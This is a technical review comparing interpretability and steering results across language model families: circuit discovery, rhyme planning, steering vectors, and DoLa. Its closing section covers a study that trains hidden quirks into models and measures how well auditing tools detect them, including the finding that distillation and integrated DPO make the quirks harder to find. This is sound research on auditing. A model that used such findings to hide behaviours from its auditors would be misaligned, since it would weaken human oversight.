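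Mahale disputes that differing circuits are interchangeable. On GPT-2, the prompts one circuit succeeded on were almost unrelated to the prompts another succeeded on, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 across circuit sizes, so many of these circuits reproduced the task poorly, and two poor circuits needn't fail on the same prompts. The results are compatible if repeating one sound procedure gives interchangeable circuits but changing the procedure often doesn't.

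### What carries over between Pythia sizes

Researchers can't compare edges directly between separately trained models. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have graphs of the same shape, but head 5 in one has no particular relation to head 5 in the other, so researchers have to compare what the components do.

The models are fairly similar in this respect on the copying task. The known mechanism uses previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came before it, and induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. In every model above 70M, heads with the induction pattern were overrepresented among the components common to all five versions, and in Pythia-1.4B all 25 such heads were among those components. Heads with the induction pattern were also more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers.

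This fits an older result from Tigges and colleagues, who in 2024 followed several circuits through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the algorithms stayed stable while the individual components carrying them out changed.

The search method can still create a false difference between model sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the copying task, which lets us compare two methods on each of five models.

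| Model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit of equal size | Relative size at which EAP-IG recovers half the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5× |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2× |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3× |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5× |

A team using only EAP-IG might report that the copying circuit disappears as models grow. ACDC finds a compact circuit in the same models, so the apparent disappearance is due to the method. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, and its top edges may not form a connected path, whereas ACDC tests each edge with previously pruned edges already removed.

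ACDC isn't always better. Seth and colleagues obtained a faithfulness of 1.00 with EAP-IG and 0.21 with ACDC on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They required every method to keep the same number of components, which suits ACDC poorly because it normally determines the circuit's size itself.

### Twelve circuits in six model families

Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with the same settings on six models from different families. They used the indirect-object task and a greater-than task, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year. The table gives faithfulness under patching, which replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and under ablation, which sets them to zero.

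| Model | Indirect object, patching | Indirect object, ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

By patching, all twelve circuits look equally good. By ablation, the indirect-object search seems to have failed on Gemma and succeeded completely on Phi-2.

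Activations from a corrupted prompt can still carry the information that a name should come next, because the prompt is still an English sentence about two people and a bill. Zero ablation removes that information and may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. On the copying task, circuits that worked well with corrupted activations also fell to near-chance accuracy under zero ablation in the larger Pythia models.

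Gemma's 0.24 is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an indirect-object circuit. Its greater-than circuit scored 0.86 by ablation, higher than those of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, so Gemma doesn't always score poorly under zero ablation. On the indirect-object task, though, Gemma's circuit beat a random subgraph of equal size by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 7.2 for Llama. Repeating the ablation with average activations instead of zeros would show how much of the gap between models comes from using zeros.

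The high patching scores are also less impressive than they look, because each circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components. Keeping that many also inflates the stability scores. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, but two random selections of 70% would overlap by about 0.54. The same search runs on six families and gives repeatable rankings, but Seth and colleagues didn't match the components by role, so the results don't show that the families use the same mechanism.

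### When and where an attention head develops

Researchers can use Trott's five kinds of correspondence (function, depth, timing, connections and region of weight space) to say what they are matching. The copying results support a correspondence in function and connections across Pythia sizes. Trott tested timing and depth for previous-token heads, using nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that a token gave to the token just before it. Trott computed these scores at 16 points in training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

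Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to every seed and size accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their attention to the previous token peaked higher.

The depth of the heads was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, although the architecture and training data were the same. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. A one-layer difference between two models would therefore be unremarkable, since changing the seed can produce it.

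The agreement in timing is easier to achieve than it looks from the 95% figure, because all the curves start low, rise once and level off, and any curves of that shape will correlate strongly if they rise at about the same time. Most of the checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, so differences later in training would be hard to see. Every model belongs to one family trained on the same text, so it is unclear whether the timing would hold for Llama or Gemma.

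Trott identified the heads by their attention pattern and did not test what they contribute to predictions. A team could test this by switching off the highest-scoring head in each seed's model and measuring how much copying gets worse. If the drop varies widely between seeds, heads that look alike and develop at similar points in training may still contribute different amounts to copying.

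## Rhyme planning: from Claude 3.5 Haiku to small open models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line to end with it.

The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through a CLT with 30 million features. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then suppressed both features and injected one for "green" at each prompt token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. Suppressing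 "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Even on this model, the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. They couldn't tell whether their CLT had missed the features in the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

### Three claims, tested on four small models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and the CLT are both proprietary. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of intervention on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, using six open CLTs. The main test covered seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme sound. Jacopin split the original result into three claims:

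- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the line break.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

All seven combinations had a single effective position, but it was the last token of the prompt (in one case the token before it), where the model was about to output the rhyme word. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected rhyme. The effect was detectable in 247 of them, always strongest at the last token.

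The last token probably isn't where the model chooses its rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features on three of the combinations, 25 of 30 also raised the probability of their own top word most at that token. Any direction that promotes a word has the most effect there. But the rhyme features had a much larger effect than the random ones, at least on two models. They raised the injected word's probability to 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama, while no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.003.

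Steering at the line break had no comparable effect. On Gemma, the injected word's probability stayed at about 0.00000005 when Jacopin steered at any line break, while the same intervention at the last token raised it to 0.457. Across the 444 pairs, steering at a line break never raised the probability to more than 3.3 times its background level.

To look for a stored plan, Jacopin counted the active features whose decoder directions point towards the upcoming rhyme. On Gemma, they made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at tokens in the middle of a line, compared with 1.02% and 2.06% on Llama. In three of the Qwen3 combinations, the rate was higher at line breaks than mid-line, by at most 0.07 percentage points, although Jacopin writes that this never happens. Differences this small mean little with only one prompt per combination.

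Jacopin's earlier *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) described the results of similar experiments as consistent with Anthropic's. The newer analysis confirms the single position but notes that it differs from Anthropic's. It also corrects an error in the earlier code, which read the activations after the MLP, although the CLT had been trained on those before it. Three rhyme features had therefore appeared active at Gemma's last token. With the correct activations, all three were exactly zero.

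### What changed besides the model

| | Anthropic's experiment | Jacopin's main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters |
| CLT size | 30 million features | 426,000 to 2.5 million features, or 16,000 to 20,000 per layer |
| How researchers found features | Tracing back from the word the model wrote | Searching for decoder directions that promote rhyming words |
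| Prompt | Leaves the model to write the whole line | Ends just before the rhyme word |
| Steering strength | No figure reported | Eight values from 0.5 to 100 |

The open CLTs are about 12 to 70 times smaller than Anthropic's, counted over all layers. The change in how features were found may matter even more, because a search through decoder directions favours features that make the model say "around" immediately over those that represent it as a word to reach later.

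The suppression half of the intervention also changed. Anthropic's researchers had suppressed active features. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations, the suppressed features were already inactive at the last token, so pushing them below zero added another steering direction.

### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that ends just before the rhyme word leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts at the line break after the third line, steered there, and let the models write the fourth line. This test used four combinations and produced 8,640 lines, including controls.

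The intervention affected only the next word. On Gemma with the 426,000-feature CLT, 703 of 720 steered lines began with the injected word "around", and none of the unsteered lines did. A typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the poem's original rhyme.

On the same combination, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. Some of these lines ended in the injected word itself, "around". Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily explain.

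Jacopin also counted only lines that didn't contain "around". Among these, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 without steering to zero with it. Jacopin interprets this to mean that steering removed rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That goes too far, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the word. At the unsteered rate of about 2%, we would expect fewer than one of those 17 to end in the injected rhyme.

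The effect is far below 70% whichever count we use. The test could have detected redirection in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination, so the short prompts don't explain the missing effect at the line break. The injected features may still have been the wrong kind.

### How much of the effect size comes from the transcoder

The table gives the best result for each combination in the main test. The names mntss and BlueLightAI refer to the developers of the CLTs.

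| Subject model | CLT | Rhyme | Best strength | Rise over baseline | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426k | -out | 25 | 9,974,880× | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524k | -ee | 25 | 806,260× | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16k per layer | -ation | 25 | 33,860× | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20k per layer | -teen | 1 | 157× | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20k per layer | -teen | 5 | 16.4× | 0.0000018 |
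| Qwen3-0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20k per layer | -ation | 10 | 5.4× | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20k per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8× | 0.0000008 |

The rise over baseline varies by more than six orders of magnitude, and Jacopin attributes this to the transcoder rather than the model. The best evidence is that two CLTs on Qwen3-0.6B gave 33,860× and 5.4× for the same rhyme. But the mntss CLTs cover only Gemma and Llama, and the BlueLightAI ones cover only Qwen3, so the gap between these groups could come from the models, the CLTs or both.

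The choice of a single feature can matter as much as the choice of CLT. On Qwen3-0.6B with the 16k CLT, the feature that best represented the whole rhyme group gave a rise of 3.5×, while the feature closest to the target word, "myself", gave 33,860×. For the -teen rhyme, the broader feature worked better by a factor of three. Jacopin had a similar problem when ranking Llama's CLT features automatically. Steering had almost no effect when the ranking considered only each feature's own layer, but raised the target's probability by about 0.9 when the ranking also considered later layers.

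CLT quality is therefore a serious confound in any comparison of model sizes. The smaller Qwen3 model responded more strongly than the larger one for both rhymes, but this could reflect how well each CLT was trained. All four probabilities were also below 0.00001, so their order is weak evidence about planning.

Poor CLT quality doesn't easily explain the result at the line break, though, because on Gemma and Llama the features failed there even though they worked well at the last token. The CLT may still have missed the features that carry the plan.

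### Replacing the whole state at the line break

Activation patching can test this without a transcoder. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. While Gemma 2 2B processed one poem, Jacopin replaced its residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the one from the other poem. If the line break controlled the rhyme, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme.

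That happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4%. Gemma rhymed correctly in only about 30% of these lines, so even a fully effective patch would probably have redirected at most about 30%.

The line break did contain some information about the preceding word. The replaced vectors differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, and patching slightly changed how the next line began. But Gemma didn't appear to use that information for the rhyme.

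This is much better evidence than the feature searches, because it doesn't depend on a CLT's size, training budget or features. But it comes from only one model, because Llama rhymed too rarely on these prompts to be tested. Jacopin also doesn't report patching the last word of the third line, which would have been a useful positive control. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) used their own causal criteria and reached a similar conclusion about Gemma-2-2B. They found that the model improvised on the poem task, although it sometimes planned when writing code.

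### Planning in larger Qwen3 models

If CLTs aren't the reason, the small models may simply not plan their rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, each of which has 163,840 features and predicts only its own layer's MLP output.

Their definition of planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, that representation also changes the words in between so that the later word fits.

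The first tests used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 4B and 8B models did less well than the 14B model, but strengthening their features for the planned word made "an" much more likely. Strengthening random features didn't have this effect.

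For poetry, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines. They found features for the sounds in each line's ending rhyme, multiplied those features' activations by −3, and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme at 7 times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and smaller models less often. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

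Evidence of backward planning in the couplets was weak. When Hanna and Ameisen steered towards the new rhyme, the models reached it about as often from the original wording of the second line as from the wording produced under steering. So steering didn't produce wording that led to the new rhyme any better.

Dictionary size probably doesn't explain the improvement with scale. Every model had the same number of features per layer, so the larger models had fewer features relative to the length of their activation vectors. The transcoders' quality could still differ between model sizes. The study also doesn't test the line-break claim directly, because it steered at the end of the opening line rather than comparing the line break with the word before it.

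### Scale alone doesn't explain the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) made that comparison by patching 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They took pairs of opening lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear", and measured how often a patch switched the model to the other rhyme. The table gives results from patching all layers at once.

| Subject model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
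|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In all the other models, patching the line break worked at most 7% of the time. Gemma-3-27B is a positive control because it shows that patching can detect a line-break effect. The high scores for the last word show that patching also works on the models where the line break has no effect.

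A model may need to be large to plan a rhyme at the line break, but size alone isn't enough. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, yet it doesn't appear to use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training explains the difference. They used only five prompt pairs, and at the best single layer of Gemma-3-27B the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the 67% figure is rough.

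They also trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the next line. A team using only probes could therefore have reported that all three models plan at the line break, although only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences by steering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked on all of them. Steering at the line break worked well only on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

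Gemma 2 9B also provides a positive control for dictionary features. One feature in an open SAE with 16,000 entries activates on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after them, but not on the line break that ends the couplet. Maar and colleagues steered at the line break with the difference between this feature and one for words rhyming with "deep". On one prompt, the model produced the intended rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks, which fits the fact that steering failed there.

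So a modest open dictionary can find a rhyme plan at the line break when the model has one. This is an imperfect control for Jacopin's experiment, because it used an SAE and the feature represented a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a specific word, either "light" or "night", they could change its probability by at most 20 percentage points on Gemma 2 9B and 50 on Gemma 3 27B.

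These studies also use the word "planning" differently. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, partly because steering at the first line's last word changes the rhyme. But this steering may just change which word the model treats as the end of the first line, which would also affect a model that improvises its rhymes. Their stronger evidence is that the second line usually leads towards its rhyme. When they removed the first line and the rhyme word and had the model fill in the last word again, it chose the same rhyme sound more often than chance.

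### Steering with the same multiplier

Maar and colleagues built each steering direction $d$ from the difference between a model's mean activations for two rhyme sounds, and multiplied it by $m = 1.5$ for every model. Jacopin tried a version of this method on three models and found that the length of $d$ was 4.0 on Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 on Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 on Gemma 2 2B. The longest is 29 times the shortest, although Jacopin calls the variation tenfold, so using the same multiplier for every model adds vectors of very different lengths.

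That doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair. With $m = 1$, adding $d$ moves the average activation for one rhyme exactly to the average for the other, whatever the scale of the model's activations. If one model's activations were all ten times as large, $d$ would be ten times as long and have the same relative effect. A more useful measure is

$$\rho = \frac{m\,\|d\|}{\|x\|}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and position. Even with equal $\rho$, models may tolerate different amounts of steering, so a fair comparison should try several values of $m$ on each model. Jacopin did compare models at equal $m\|d\|$ and found that steering increased rhyming on Gemma but reduced it on Llama. But equal absolute lengths can still be very different relative to each model's activations.

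Jacopin's replication also departed from the published method by steering at a fixed depth and measuring how often the model rhymed at all. Maar and colleagues chose the best layer and position for each model and counted lines ending in the intended rhyme. In the replication, Llama 3.2 3B's rhyming rate fell from 60% to 30%, a change of only six lines. Maar and colleagues' choice of layer may compensate for some differences in scale, but where line-break steering failed at $m = 1.5$, it might still work with another multiplier. This is less of a concern for the models Ma and Rui also studied, because their patching results agree and patching has no multiplier.

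### What the failed replication excludes

Jacopin's experiments rule out an effect close to Claude's 70% for the features tested at the line break. On Gemma 2 2B, they also make it unlikely that the state at the line break controls the rhyme by itself. Patching found no such effect even without a transcoder, so the most likely reason is that this model works differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect size at the last token also varies hugely, but much of that variation probably comes from the CLTs and the choice of features.

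Jacopin describes the line-break claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. None of the experiments tested Claude, and the feature-based tests could miss a plan that doesn't show up in decoder directions. Patching addresses that problem only for Gemma 2 2B, and it could miss a plan that the model stores in more than one place. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when they blocked later tokens from attending to only the last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both. A smaller model might likewise keep a copy of the rhyme at the line break but rely mainly on the last word.

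Comparing Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B would be a good way to settle the question, since steering at the line break already works on the larger model. A team could run the same pairs of poems through both models and patch the last word, the line break, and then the two together. It could then train CLTs on both models by the same recipe, find features by tracing back from the rhyme word as Anthropic did, and inject them at the line break.

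If patching and the traced features both work at the line break on the 9B model but not on the 2B model, the models differ. If traced features also redirect the rhyme on the 2B model, Jacopin's way of finding features was at fault. If patching works on the 9B model but its CLT reveals no planned-word features, the CLT is inadequate, and not finding such features on the 2B model would be little evidence about that model.

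## Steering and auditing tools across model families and training methods

The rhyme studies followed one finding across a few dozen models. Other studies have tested a method on many models, or on many versions of one model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The papers that introduced these methods had used only a handful of models.

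### DoLa on ten models

DoLa aims to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and so gives a next-token prediction at every depth. DoLa scores each token $t$ by

$$\log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(t)}{q_{\text{early}}(t)}$$

where $q_{\text{final}}$ is the model's normal prediction and $q_{\text{early}}$ is the logit lens prediction at the earlier layer that differs most from it. The reasoning is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be true.

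The original paper tested DoLa only on first-generation Llama models. The table shows, for seven of the ten models, the share of probability on true answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Subject model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
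| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Even the gain on Llama 7B is smaller than the rise to 0.64 that the original paper reported. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original code treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities, so an answer's length could affect its score. Pythia's gain doesn't carry over to a second factuality test, where its accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.

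Poor settings probably did not cause the failures, because Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of early layers and several values of DoLa's other setting, with little effect. They argue that the method's assumption is wrong for these models. When they plotted the logit lens predictions layer by layer, true and false answers both had low probabilities until the same late layer, where both rose. This leaves little useful contrast between an earlier layer and the final one.

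The cause of this late rise is still unknown. The suspected cause was the second stage of pretraining that many newer models go through, but OLMo already showed the rise after 100 billion tokens, early in its first stage.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then gives "big", a model can infer that the task is to supply the opposite. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. Researchers add it to the residual stream when the model sees "big" with no examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples. Researchers use it to overwrite the residual stream at that layer when the prompt has no examples.

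Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation, and compared the model's steered accuracy with its accuracy when it sees five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which steered accuracy passed each fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
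| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. The tuned row also uses the best number of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and the best strength, from 0.5 to 64. At the 90% mark, tuning turns 32% of all combinations from failures into successes, so someone replicating the work with default settings would wrongly blame the model in many cases. The tuned figures are somewhat inflated, because Da Silva and colleagues took the maximum over all settings on only 50 test words per task. This makes the remaining failures more convincing. Even with this advantage, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of combinations.

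Function vectors also assume that a few heads carry the task. This clearly fails for the capitals task on Mistral 7B, where the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads and kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the underlying assumptions are flawed. They are right that the assumptions don't hold in general, but several tasks did work best with few heads, so the conclusion is too strong if applied to every model.

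We also can't sort models into steerable and unsteerable ones from these results. Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. None of the architectural differences that Da Silva and colleagues examined, including depth, number of heads and vocabulary size, explained which models responded to steering.

### Whether steerability belongs to the dataset

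An earlier study had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions, each covering a trait such as sycophancy. They computed a steering direction from the difference between activations on the two answers, added it at strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

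$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the trait and $y_-$ is the other one. Steerability is the slope of the average $m$ against $\lambda$. Datasets that were easy to steer on one model tended to be easy on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

Differences in what the studies measured explain much of the conflict. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the datasets, not on the size of the effect. If three datasets have slopes of 1, 2 and 3 on one model and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is perfect even though steering barely works on the second model. A slope also reflects any change in $m$, while Da Silva and colleagues count a success only when the right word becomes the model's top choice. A small shift in $m$ can therefore give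 a positive slope in one study and no change in accuracy in the other.

The studies also used different kinds of steering, and two chat models can't represent the spread across 14 families. Even between those two, a correlation of 0.77 means the rankings share about 59% of their variance. When Tan and colleagues changed the prompts after computing the direction, the correlation fell to 0.59, which is about 34% shared variance.

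Some of the agreement may come from the question format. In many datasets, steering worked much better when the trait-showing answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, although Tan and colleagues had balanced both. In several datasets, steering moved the answers to nearly half of the questions in the wrong direction. If two models respond to the same quirks of a dataset, steering would work about equally well on both, whether or not they represent the trait in the same way.

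### Tasks the model can already do

A model's existing ability at a task depends on both the task and the model, so it could help explain both results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a simpler kind of function vector on 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. This vector is the mean activation on prompts with examples minus the mean on prompts without them. Steering worked best on tasks that the model could already do without examples or steering. The correlation between this unaided accuracy and accuracy with steering was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model.

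Part of this correlation is built in, because average accuracy under steering fell below the unsteered accuracy in at most 1% of cases. A task that starts at 80% will therefore almost always end at 80% or more. Correlating unsteered accuracy with the gain from steering would be a fairer test. It is still plausible that whether steering works will seem to depend on the task when two models share an ability, and on the model when only one has it.

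The largest gap between models was in naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog". Steering reached 90% accuracy on base Gemma and 8.5% on base Llama. Nadaf attributes such gaps to competence, but base Llama has some of the information. A small nonlinear probe put the right category among its top ten predictions 44% of the time, 26 percentage points more often than the same kind of probe with shuffled labels.

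Nadaf also found that steering can work equally well on two models but produce different logit lens results. When the instruction-tuned Mistral was steered towards the colours of objects, the right answer appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens in 92% of examples, up from 1%. On the base Llama, steering towards capitals reached 88% accuracy, yet the right answer appeared in the top ten in at most 8% of examples at any intermediate layer. A team using the logit lens to check whether steering had worked would have reported a failure on Llama.

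Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into Mistral's activations but redirect later computation in Llama and Gemma. The logit lens could also be missing answers that Llama stores in another form. In five of the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens found nothing, a nonlinear probe recovered the answer from the activations before steering.

### Checking a direction before steering with it

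Some steering failures can be predicted from the activations used to compute the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 datasets like those Tan and colleagues used, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The steering vector is the average, across training questions, of the difference between the activations for each question's two answers. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as their average.

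Suppose a dataset on flattery mixes $n$ kinds of flattery in equal parts, and the model represents each kind along its own direction, with all the directions perpendicular and equally strong. The cosine similarity between each difference and the average is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 for one kind, 0.71 for two and 0.5 for four. With four kinds, the steering vector is an average that matches none of them well.

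The other predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering direction. After projecting them onto it, Braun computes

$$d' = \frac{|\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\bar{a}_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the mean and variance of the projections for each answer. A larger $d'$ goes with more reliable steering. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

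Braun used one model, so the results show why some datasets are hard to steer, but we can only infer that the same measures would explain differences between models. Still, the measures take little compute to run on both models in a failed replication. If the differences agree well on one model and badly on the other, the second model's vector was probably weak from the start, and trying more steering strengths is unlikely to help. But a model could also show low agreement despite having one clean direction for the trait. The trait-showing answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", so a strong representation of the letter itself would scatter the differences.

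Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is poor evidence that they do different things.

Layer choice is a separate problem, because the best layer for a probe may be a bad one for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for a probe ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%.

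On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probing worked best at the last of 28 layers. Steering there raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.02, the same as steering with a random direction. Steering at four middle layers at once raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The last layer is also an extreme case, since no later layer can act on the change. These experiments did scale the added vector to the length of the activations, unlike the rhyme studies that used a fixed multiplier.

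### One behaviour, seven training methods

The studies so far compare models that differ in nearly everything. *The Model Organism Lottery* keeps the base model and the behaviour the same and varies how the behaviour is trained in. Its 61 models, each fine-tuned from OLMo2-1B or Gemma-3-1B, have one of three harmless quirks: they believe false facts about baking cakes, prefer Italian food, or bring up submarines in military contexts.

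Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of better and worse replies (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It puts the quirk into part of the data from OLMo's original DPO stage and then repeats that stage.

A model that shows its quirk more often would be easier to audit for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. On new prompts, every version was within six percentage points of the integrated one except OLMo trained on documents about cakes, which showed the quirk slightly less often. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared 0.14% of the time on average.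 The researchers also had a language model guess each quirk from ordinary outputs. It guessed too well on the document-trained OLMo submarine models, so they left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

They then tried four auditing tools. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The second steers a model with the average difference between its activations and those of the model it came from, so that the quirk shows up in unrelated text. The other two are the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for changes in representation between layers.

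Large differences remained after the matching. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for nearly every quirk on both base models, but the logit lens did relatively well on the integrated Italian-food model. Adding unrelated text, which many researchers expect to hide a quirk, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

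The largest drop came from distillation, where a fresh model learns from the outputs of a model that already has the quirk. The researchers trained 96 such students, each from whichever of the two base models its teacher didn't use. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models and 16% of the time in students that showed it about as often. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the rate was 6%. The researchers suggest that unusual training text leaves an extra trace in the original models that students don't pick up from their teachers' ordinary-sounding replies.

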